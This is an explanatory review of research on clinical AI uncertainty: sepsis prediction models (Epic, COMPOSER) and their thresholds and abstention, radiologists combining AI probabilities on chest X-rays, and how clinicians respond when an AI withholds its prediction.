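
Version 2, released in 2022, is a different kind of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients.

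Wong and colleagues compared the four systems by finding the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. The last row of the table shows the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
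| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 30 would set off an alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also raise more false alarms. A nurse who changed hospitals would have to relearn which scores are worrying, and she couldn't tell that from the score itself.

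The scores run from 0 to 100, so staff could easily read them as percentages and overestimate the risk. Every patient flagged at Emory had reached a score of at least 37, but only 25% had sepsis. At MetroHealth, flagged patients had reached at least 35, and 20% had sepsis. A higher score at one hospital also doesn't mean a higher risk than a lower score at another. MetroHealth's threshold is higher than Oregon's, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis.

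The model's score is not a probability, and Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their silent test at Mass General Brigham, where staff did not see the scores, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9, although Epic suggests starting at 25. They report a calibration error of 0.05 for the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. A program that showed a risk of zero for everyone would have had a smaller error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis by this definition.

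A doctor therefore can't compare the score directly with a treatment threshold. Her hospital could help by using its own records to show, beside each score, how many past patients with that score developed sepsis. The disclosure rules for medical software determine how much the vendor must tell the hospital.

A useful display would also have to give a time window. The positive predictive values of 13% to 26% refer to sepsis at any point in the stay. When Wong and colleagues looked only four hours ahead, sepsis followed 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals around Boston that had not retrained the model. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one.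 Judged prediction by prediction over the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method makes the model look better because, for patients who develop sepsis, it counts only the last eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alarms.

Even the four-system results may be somewhat too favourable. Staff could see version 2's alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the sepsis definition Wong and colleagues used. They also left out patients who met that definition in their first hour without a complete blood count, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

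### How COMPOSER decides not to answer

COMPOSER is designed to detect such limits for each patient, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. Every hour, it takes in 40 items such as heart rate, blood tests and age. It gives fresh measurements full weight and older ones less, then condenses everything into a short list of numbers that represents the patient's condition that hour.

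The next stage uses conformal prediction. Usually, the developer sets aside a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses, measures how poorly each patient fits their diagnosis, and sets a cutoff that, say, 95% of them meet. For a new patient, the software tries every possible diagnosis and keeps those that meet the cutoff. The answer may contain one diagnosis, several or none. COMPOSER uses the same kind of comparison to decide whether to answer at all. It stores two collections of examples from its training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it, and proceeds as follows.

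1. It measures how closely the new patient's list of numbers resembles each example in the sepsis collection, and adds up the similarities. A low total means a poor match.
2. It calculates the same kind of total for each stored example, by comparing it with the others.
3. It works out the share of stored examples that match as poorly as the new patient or worse. This share is called the p-value.
4. It repeats these steps with the other collection. If the p-value is 0.05 or less for both, it labels the hour "indeterminate". Otherwise it passes the data to a neural network, which calculates the risk of sepsis.

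Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 20 of the non-sepsis examples match as poorly as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, and COMPOSER abstains. If instead 200 of the non-sepsis examples match that poorly, the second p-value is 0.20, and the patient gets a score. Getting a score means only that the model has learned from patients like her, and she may still have sepsis.

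The test therefore deals with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from unfamiliar patients or missing data. It does little about aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a patient whose symptoms fit both sepsis and a heart attack may resemble hundreds of stored examples, and COMPOSER would give her a score even though the two diagnoses are about equally likely.

The usual statistical guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't fully apply to COMPOSER, because Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples by how complete the data were and how well the model had predicted them, rather than at random. They also put more emphasis on catching sepsis than on avoiding false alarms when choosing them. If the examples had been a random sample of the same hospital's patients, at most about 5% of hours should have failed the test. COMPOSER abstained far more often than that, probably in many cases because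 measurements were missing.

The guarantee can also be misleading where it does apply. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, set up a colon tissue classifier whose answers should include the right tissue type 90% of the time. That rate held on average across many calibration sets, but a hospital would normally calibrate only once. With sets of 10 images, 19% of the sets gave a rate below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with sets of 200.

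A change of population can do more damage. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, the share of answers that included the true diagnosis fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% when the models were used on patients from another source. Two of the models still gave a single answer for almost everybody, which would have looked like certainty. Such a fall is a clear warning, but whoever runs the system can see it only after learning the patients' true diagnoses. COMPOSER's check needs no diagnosis and runs before the score appears.

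### Fewer false alarms

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two health systems, San Diego and Emory. It abstained, labelling the hour indeterminate, in about 20% of hours for patients without sepsis and 8% of hours for patients who were developing it. In the median group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had every relevant hour labelled indeterminate.

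At Emory, which had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network that used the same inputs and always answered. The rate was 85% lower in intensive care, at 0.043 per patient per hour instead of 0.296, and 78% lower in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that would mean about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with this reduction, but the models also differed in other ways. For example, the simpler network lacked the stage that discounts old measurements. In intensive care, the simpler network wrongly flagged 33% of the hours without sepsis, while COMPOSER wrongly flagged 9%. COMPOSER abstained in 25% to 28% of the hours without sepsis across the intensive care groups. Abstention alone could therefore explain the difference of 24 percentage points only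 if nearly all the hours in which COMPOSER abstained would otherwise have caused false alarms.

The positive predictive values are also puzzling because they were almost the same in intensive care, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. A model that catches a similar share of cases with far fewer false alarms should have a much higher value, so the false alarm figures and the predictive values may be based on different ways of counting alarms.

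The study also compared COMPOSER directly with Epic's alert in San Diego in 2019 and 2020, before version 2 existed. In intensive care, COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, it gave almost as many as Epic's alert (0.047 per patient per hour against 0.050), and its positive predictive value was lower, at 21% against 36%. But it warned earlier there, at a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotics order against 0.6 hours. These results are weak evidence of how COMPOSER would compare with version 2, which is considerably better than the version tested.

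### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold and a nurse opened the chart, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that she suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in more than half of cases. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average.

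*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 patients with sepsis from the first five months after COMPOSER's launch with 5,065 from the two years before. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends, the season and the patients' condition predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. After the launch, 53% of patients received the full recommended treatment, compared with a predicted 48%.

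More than half of the mortality difference depends on that prediction. Before the launch, 10.3% of patients had died, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the five months included a winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But both emergency departments used COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group to confirm that deaths would have risen without it.

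The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Nurses also received training and regular feedback as part of the launch, which may by itself have made them more alert to sepsis. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics, so the study can't show whether the alarm did more good than harm overall.

Even if COMPOSER did save lives, its ability to abstain may not have been the reason. A small randomised trial found benefits from an Epic alarm that could not abstain. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes the trial, in which 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with a warning flag that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the flag group got antibiotics sooner (a median of 2.3 hours against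 3.0) and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5). An alarm with mediocre accuracy can evidently help if someone acts on it promptly.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alarms measured what happened to patients or their care in practice. Boussina and colleagues called for randomised trials at several centres. Two studies from 2025 used COMPOSER without testing whether it saves lives. One of them, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER's score only to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis.

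### What staff should do with an indeterminate result

The San Diego nurses were apparently not told when COMPOSER abstained. Their alert appeared when a score passed the threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate results. A nurse would have seen no alert whether COMPOSER scored the patient below the threshold or abstained. Showing nothing after an abstention spares her a false alarm, but it doesn't prompt her to look more closely.

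Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. The label does carry some information. Suppose 300 of every 10,000 patient-hours come from people who are developing sepsis. At the study's abstention rates, COMPOSER would label 24 of those hours indeterminate, along with 1,940 of the other 9,700. The chance of sepsis in an indeterminate hour would then be 1.2%, compared with 3% overall. Urgently sending a doctor to every such patient would waste a lot of time.

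An indeterminate result would be more useful if it came with a reason. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating patients with many missing measurements, for whom the software could recommend further blood tests, from those whose data are complete but unusual. They also suggest that hospitals track the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results, since a rise could mean that the model needs retraining. Experiments are still needed to find out how clinicians behave when an AI openly leaves a decision to them.

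The developers have since worked on the other kind of uncertainty, in patients who are familiar but ambiguous. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), when a patient's score is between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it. The system then raises an alarm only if sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In a silent test on 754 emergency visits, the positive predictive value rose from 25% to 58%, while the share of cases caught stayed at 71%.

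The scoring favoured the new system, however. For a patient with sepsis, an alarm counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but for a patient without it, an alarm counted as false only if sepsis came first. Some alarms that would have interrupted a nurse needlessly may therefore not have been counted as false. The system also resolves uncertainty without showing it to staff, who would still see either an alarm or nothing.

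## Radiologists given an AI's probabilities

An AI can display its probability for each possible finding, rather than raise an alarm, and leave the clinician to combine it with her own judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average. The study first appeared in 2023, and the August 2026 version traces this failure to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined evidence, one of which can make even honest probabilities harmful.

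### Four ways to read an X-ray

The radiologists assessed a total of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. They worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how probable it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung where something such as fluid or pus has replaced the air) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

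Most participants (159) read 60 patients' cases each and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, all from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes once she sees the AI's.

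The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which used only the image and not the patient's history. Before starting, participants read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its output.

Many of these findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York set the reference standard. They saw both the X-ray and the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the five experts, who could all be wrong about the same patient.

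### No average gain from a better-than-average AI

CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the participants. A formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information. The table shows the results when the radiologists combined the estimates themselves. Distances are in percentage points, and the experts' verdict counts as 0% or 100%.

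| | X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the experts' verdict | 22.6 | +0.3 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| Distance from the AI's probability | 21.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since they moved their estimates nearly a fifth of the way to its probability. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read these X-rays at Stanford, and a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

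Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding moved radiologists' assessments closer to the experts' when it was below 20%, but further away when it was in the middle of the scale. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but worsened the assessments of those who were already correctly confident that a finding was absent. Few X-rays received a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of showing radiologists a high probability that a finding is present.

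Some of these results depend on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the experts' verdicts with the pooled readings of the participants themselves, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the participants. In cases where the experts were clearly on one side of 50%, the benefit of clinical history shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. The experts had also seen the history, which may have brought the participants who saw it closer to the experts' verdicts. The lack of a large gain from the AI is more secure, because its average effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.9 across the alternative standards.

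A later analysis, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found a small gain using a simpler measure. It covered all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability, and counted a radiologist as correct if they were on the same side of 50% as the experts. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

### Probabilities that were probably too high

Two averages in Agarwal and colleagues' appendix suggest that the AI overstated risk, though the paper does not print a calibration curve for it. The AI's mean probability was about 31% in the largest group of participants, while the experts judged the two main findings present in 14.7% of cases. If both averages cover the same findings, as seems likely, the AI was not calibrated even on average. The experts' cutoff does not explain the gap, because lowering it from 50% to 30% would have changed the verdict in about 6% of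 cases and raised the rate only to roughly 21%.

This matters because participants had reason to take the percentages literally. A comprehension question before the experiment asked whether an 80% prediction meant 80 cases in 100. If the AI's figures were all double the true risk, patients given a 30% prediction would have an average risk of 15%, but a radiologist who had already estimated 15% would take the prediction as a sign that the risk was higher. Participants did tend to raise their estimates when the AI showed between 20% and 60%, although according to the data they should have lowered them.

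Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found a related pattern among 140 of the participants. Seeing the AI's probability increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points when it was 20 to 40 points too high, but reduced their error by 2.7 points when it was too low by the same amount. A likely reason is that the radiologists also overestimated risk. Their average estimate for the two main findings was 23%, so a low figure from the AI often pulled them in the right direction. Yu and colleagues warn that such comparisons cannot establish how the radiologists reasoned.

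No group in the experiment saw recalibrated probabilities, so some of the harm that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to uncertain predictions may have come from overstated probabilities.

### The Bayesian benchmark

To judge how well the radiologists used the AI, Agarwal and colleagues needed a standard of ideal use. They took it from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that follows from combining two pieces of evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. If a finding has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs in patients with the finding than in patients without it:

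new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose that 20% of the patients sent for a certain X-ray have fluid in their lungs, and that the AI displays 60% for one of them. The AI is calibrated, so 60% of the patients who get this reading have fluid. The reading therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a likelihood ratio of 6. A radiologist who has studied the same patient also puts the chance of fluid at 20%. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, her odds should rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%.

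To describe what people do instead, Agarwal and colleagues add two weights, b for the AI's evidence and d for the radiologist's own:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger. If the radiologist has b = 0.5 and d = 1, she in effect takes the square root of the AI's likelihood ratio. Her odds rise only to 0.25 × 2.45 = 0.61, so her final probability is 38% instead of 60%.

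Underweighting the AI's probability in this way wastes information, but it cannot make her decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, because she moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If the treatment threshold is 30%, she crosses it, as she should. If it is 50%, she wrongly withholds treatment, but she would also have withheld it at her initial estimate of 20%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for every threshold as long as she gives her own evidence its full weight. It does not hold for automation bias, because a radiologist who overreacts to the AI can cross a threshold that she should have stayed below.

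### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray. The AI's probability may be higher partly because of a shadow that she has already noticed and allowed for. The right likelihood ratio is the one that applies among patients for whom she would have given the same estimate, and it may be much smaller than 6. If it is 2, her odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If she instead treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own and uses the full ratio of 6, she will arrive at 60%.

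The AI's 60% is still honest and calibrated, because 60% of all the patients who receive that display have fluid. But it is too high for the smaller group whom this radiologist has put at 20%. If 300 of 900 patients in that group have fluid and the treatment threshold is 50%, she treats none of them without the AI and misses 300 cases. With the AI, she treats all 900, 600 of them needlessly. Her errors double, and at this threshold the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

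Underweighting can offset this mistake. If she also takes the square root of 6, she ends at 38%, close to the correct 33%. But underweighting doesn't help when the overlap reverses the meaning of the AI's output. Suppose she has noticed a large, obvious shadow, and the AI usually shows 90% when fluid causes such a shadow. If it shows 60%, that is high for patients in general but low for one with such a shadow, so she should become less confident that the cause is fluid. If she ignores the overlap, she becomes more confident, however little weight she gives the AI.

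Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect, meaning neglect of shared evidence. To look for it in the repeated readings, they used a statistical model to estimate how likely each finding was, given both the radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's output. The model estimates from the data what the AI's output implies, so this benchmark corrects for any overstatement in the displayed figures.

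They then compared three versions of the updating formula. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI's fitted best, and only that version reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. Its estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own. With these weights, the radiologist who starts at 20% and receives AI evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would end at about 32%. Distrust of the AI does not obviously explain the low weight, since only 16% of participants called it inaccurate in a closing survey. Fear of being sued for ruling something out does not obviously explain it either, because participants lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

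Agarwal and colleagues also divided the readings according to what ignoring the overlap would do.

| Effect of ignoring shared evidence | Share of readings | Change in distance from the experts when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, AI's evidence not exaggerated | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, AI's evidence exaggerated | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

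Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to a loss of about 0.2 points, which matches the near-zero average. The AI was very helpful in a quarter of the readings and slightly harmful in the rest.

The evidence is weaker for underweighting the AI than for neglecting shared evidence. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for miscalibration before estimating the weights, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. Participants still gave the AI less than full weight, but hardly less than they gave themselves. The version of the model with neglect of shared evidence still fit best. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they leave open whether the participants reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI, which overstated percentages could easily have given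 them.

### Dividing the work

If radiologists lose the benefit of the AI when they combine its evidence with their own, a hospital might do better to have either the AI or a radiologist read each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for using the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They weighed errors against the radiologist's time, valued at about $10 per patient. They inferred from the participants' recommendations that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a treatment threshold of about one third.

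For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. If a miss were costly enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, but would work without the AI in most of them. Ideal reasoners would use the AI's help far more often. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

The calculation covers one finding at a time. Even if the AI could decide without a radiologist whether an X-ray shows opacity, a radiologist may still need to check the heart, which would reduce the time saved. Radiologists may also read a case differently if they know the AI has passed it on, and the same may be true of any clinician when an AI withholds its prediction.

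Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol made a broader case for separate roles in a July 2025 editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The editorial proposes three arrangements:

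- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Cases are split by complexity and clarity, with some for the AI, some for the radiologist and some for both.

Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports Rajpurkar and Topol's argument that merging the two efforts invites both automation neglect and automation bias. The experiment directly supports only splitting cases. It gives some indirect support to having an AI prepare the clinical context, since history helped the radiologists a little, but nobody in the experiment used an AI to do that or to draft reports. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

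The AI's confidence also needs to be calibrated when it and the radiologist have separate roles. Suppose a hospital lets the AI clear every X-ray with a probability below 5%. If the AI is calibrated, fewer than 5 in 100 of the cleared patients will have the finding. If the hospital's patients change and the true figure becomes 10 in 100, no radiologist will notice, because none will see those X-rays. Whoever chose the cutoff now has the job of judging the AI, which used to be the radiologist's.

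### Correcting the mistakes instead

The case for separation depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. The research team has also called for training radiologists to spot inaccurate predictions and for AI that explains its decisions, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that knowing a little about how these systems work helps doctors see when an algorithm may be misleading them. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants the AI's probabilities without explanations and did not test the effect of training.

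Training would probably have to address radiologists' confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. Martin found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. The difference was about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. This result is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration with expected calibration error. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

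Explanations might be especially helpful when the AI and the radiologist rely on the same evidence. If the AI marked the shadow that had raised its probability, the radiologist could see whether she had already taken it into account. Alternatively, software could combine the two estimates. The radiologist would enter her own 20% first, and the software would display 33%, based on past cases in which a radiologist and the AI had given similar figures. Agarwal and colleagues mention such a system but warn that radiologists might adjust their estimates to steer the result.

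The possible gain from combining the two sources better seems modest for this AI, since the formula that used both raised the AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.88. A newer AI would change that gain and the best division of cases. For example, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a newer model, adapted from a general-purpose one and tested alongside radiologists on 296 patients in three Chinese hospitals. But *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out that most studies still evaluate algorithms on their own.

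The findings about people will probably still apply after CheXpert is replaced. Agarwal and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people also underweighted information from others and did not allow for overlapping evidence. Language models could increase the overlap. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with AI help. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received clinical data and a radiologist's written description of the images. Its advice about the images was therefore based on what a radiologist had already seen, so a reader who had noticed the same things should not treat its agreement as a fully independent second opinion.

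## Hospital clinicians told that the AI leaves the decision to them

Developers who test abstention usually assume that when an AI withholds its prediction, the clinician decides just as she would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians ("selective prediction" is another name for abstention). Abstention prevented some of the errors that wrong predictions caused, but the clinicians left more patients untreated than they did without AI.

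### Three treatment decisions per patient

The participants worked in hospitals across nine American states. About three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each judged nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which a person suddenly cannot breathe well enough. The condition has three common causes, each treated differently: pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (which remove excess fluid), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with steroids. A patient may have any combination of the three or none, so every case required three separate decisions. At least four physicians determined the right answers after reviewing each patient's full record.

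The AI used the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details to give each disease a score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 meant that the AI classified the disease as present. The researchers had rescaled the scores separately for each disease to put the cutoff at 50, so the scores were not probabilities. For COPD, a score just above 50 meant only that the model ranked the patient in roughly the top 8% of patients.

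All the clinicians judged the first three cases without AI, which gave a baseline. Jabbour and colleagues then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's scores for the other six cases. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that the researchers had classed as harmful. Three of the six cases contained at least one such score.

The researchers used the right answers to decide which predictions to withhold. Their stated rule was to withhold every wrong prediction and, because no real system would abstain perfectly, enough right ones to make up 11% of those withheld. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, about three of which were right. The paper's appendix describes a slightly looser rule that left some harmful predictions on display. It reports an average accuracy of 91% for the 107 displayed predictions, so about ten of them were probably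 wrong.

### Fewer needless treatments, but no fewer missed ones

The table covers only the 28 predictions that the rule withheld.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (disease present, not treated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (disease absent, treated) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions made clinicians significantly worse on all three measures. Withholding them eliminated almost all the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. When the AI abstained on a disease, clinicians did not treat 42 of every 100 patients who had it, 11 more than without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

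The exact sizes are uncertain because each row comes from a separate statistical model, and the rows are slightly inconsistent. With predictions withheld, clinicians made the right decision for 58% of patients who had the disease and 59% of those who did not. Overall accuracy should lie between these two figures, but the estimate from the accuracy model is 55%.

Abstention also looks better on diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had registered in advance as their main outcome. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these conditions correctly without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% after abstention, and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%, but neither change was statistically significant. Undertreatment was not the registered main outcome, so the evidence for it is weaker. The diagnoses are consistent with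 it, though, since clinicians seemed less ready to say that a disease was present after an abstention, whether or not the patient had it.

How much abstention helped depends on how harmful a missed treatment is compared with a needless one. Suppose the AI abstains on a disease that 100 patients have and another 100 do not. If both errors are equally harmful, the clinicians cause 71 units of harm without AI, 96 with its predictions shown and 83 with them withheld, so abstention undoes about half of the harm added by the predictions. If a missed treatment is three times as harmful as a needless one, the totals are 133, 178 and 167, and abstention undoes only about a quarter. Jabbour and colleagues think that undertreatment may well be the worse error in acute respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

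The gains on the predictions that the AI still showed appear to outweigh these losses. For those predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group shown every prediction and 83% in the group with abstention. Weighting the results by the number of predictions of each kind gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that more patients were going untreated for the conditions the AI had left to its staff.

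### What simulations assume

Researchers often evaluate abstention without observing anyone use it. They collect clinicians' unaided decisions and the AI's predictions for the same past patients, then calculate what would happen if the clinicians' decisions replaced the AI's wherever it abstained. For the cases in this experiment where the AI withheld its prediction, that method would have forecast an accuracy of 62% and a false negative rate of 31%. The clinicians' actual accuracy was 55%, and their false negative rate was 42%.

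*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) still relied on simulated clinicians and left for future work how displaying a suppressed prediction affects trust and reliance. The ethical case for abstention rests on a similar assumption, that a doctor will judge the AI's uncertain cases as well as she would have judged them alone.

The experiment shows that this assumption is unsafe, but it does not isolate the message as the cause. The cases without AI always came first, so anything else that changed after the third case could also have contributed. Tiredness might be a shared cause, because false negatives rose by almost the same amount in both groups, but it is not a convincing explanation on its own. False negatives did not rise for the conditions whose predictions remained visible, although the AI was mostly right about those. A third group that judged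 all nine cases without AI would have helped separate these effects.

The setting was also artificial. Participants spent a median of about 20 minutes on an online survey for a $50 gift card, and no patient depended on their answers. Clinicians under real pressure might examine a case more carefully when the AI abstains, or might have less time to do so. Most participants worked in academic hospitals, and the survey covered only respiratory failure. Some reluctance to treat might even be useful in an illness where needless treatment is worse than failing to treat.

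A system in clinical use would not have the right answers, so it would have to use some sign of uncertainty, such as a score near the cutoff, to decide which predictions to withhold. It would then show the errors it made with high confidence and withhold more of its correct predictions. The benefit would probably be smaller than in this experiment, though clinicians might react to each abstention in much the same way.

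### Why clinicians might undertreat

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. The first is that clinicians took the AI's abstentions as negative results. Before seeing any abstentions, they had to select the correct definition to continue the survey, which was that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But some may have guessed it or forgotten it by the time they reached a patient.

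The second is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. Suppose a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI shows a score of 85 for heart failure but leaves the decision on pneumonia to the clinician. Heart failure seems to explain the breathlessness, so the clinician gives a diuretic and stops looking for other causes. This could happen only when the AI answers some questions about a patient and defers on others.

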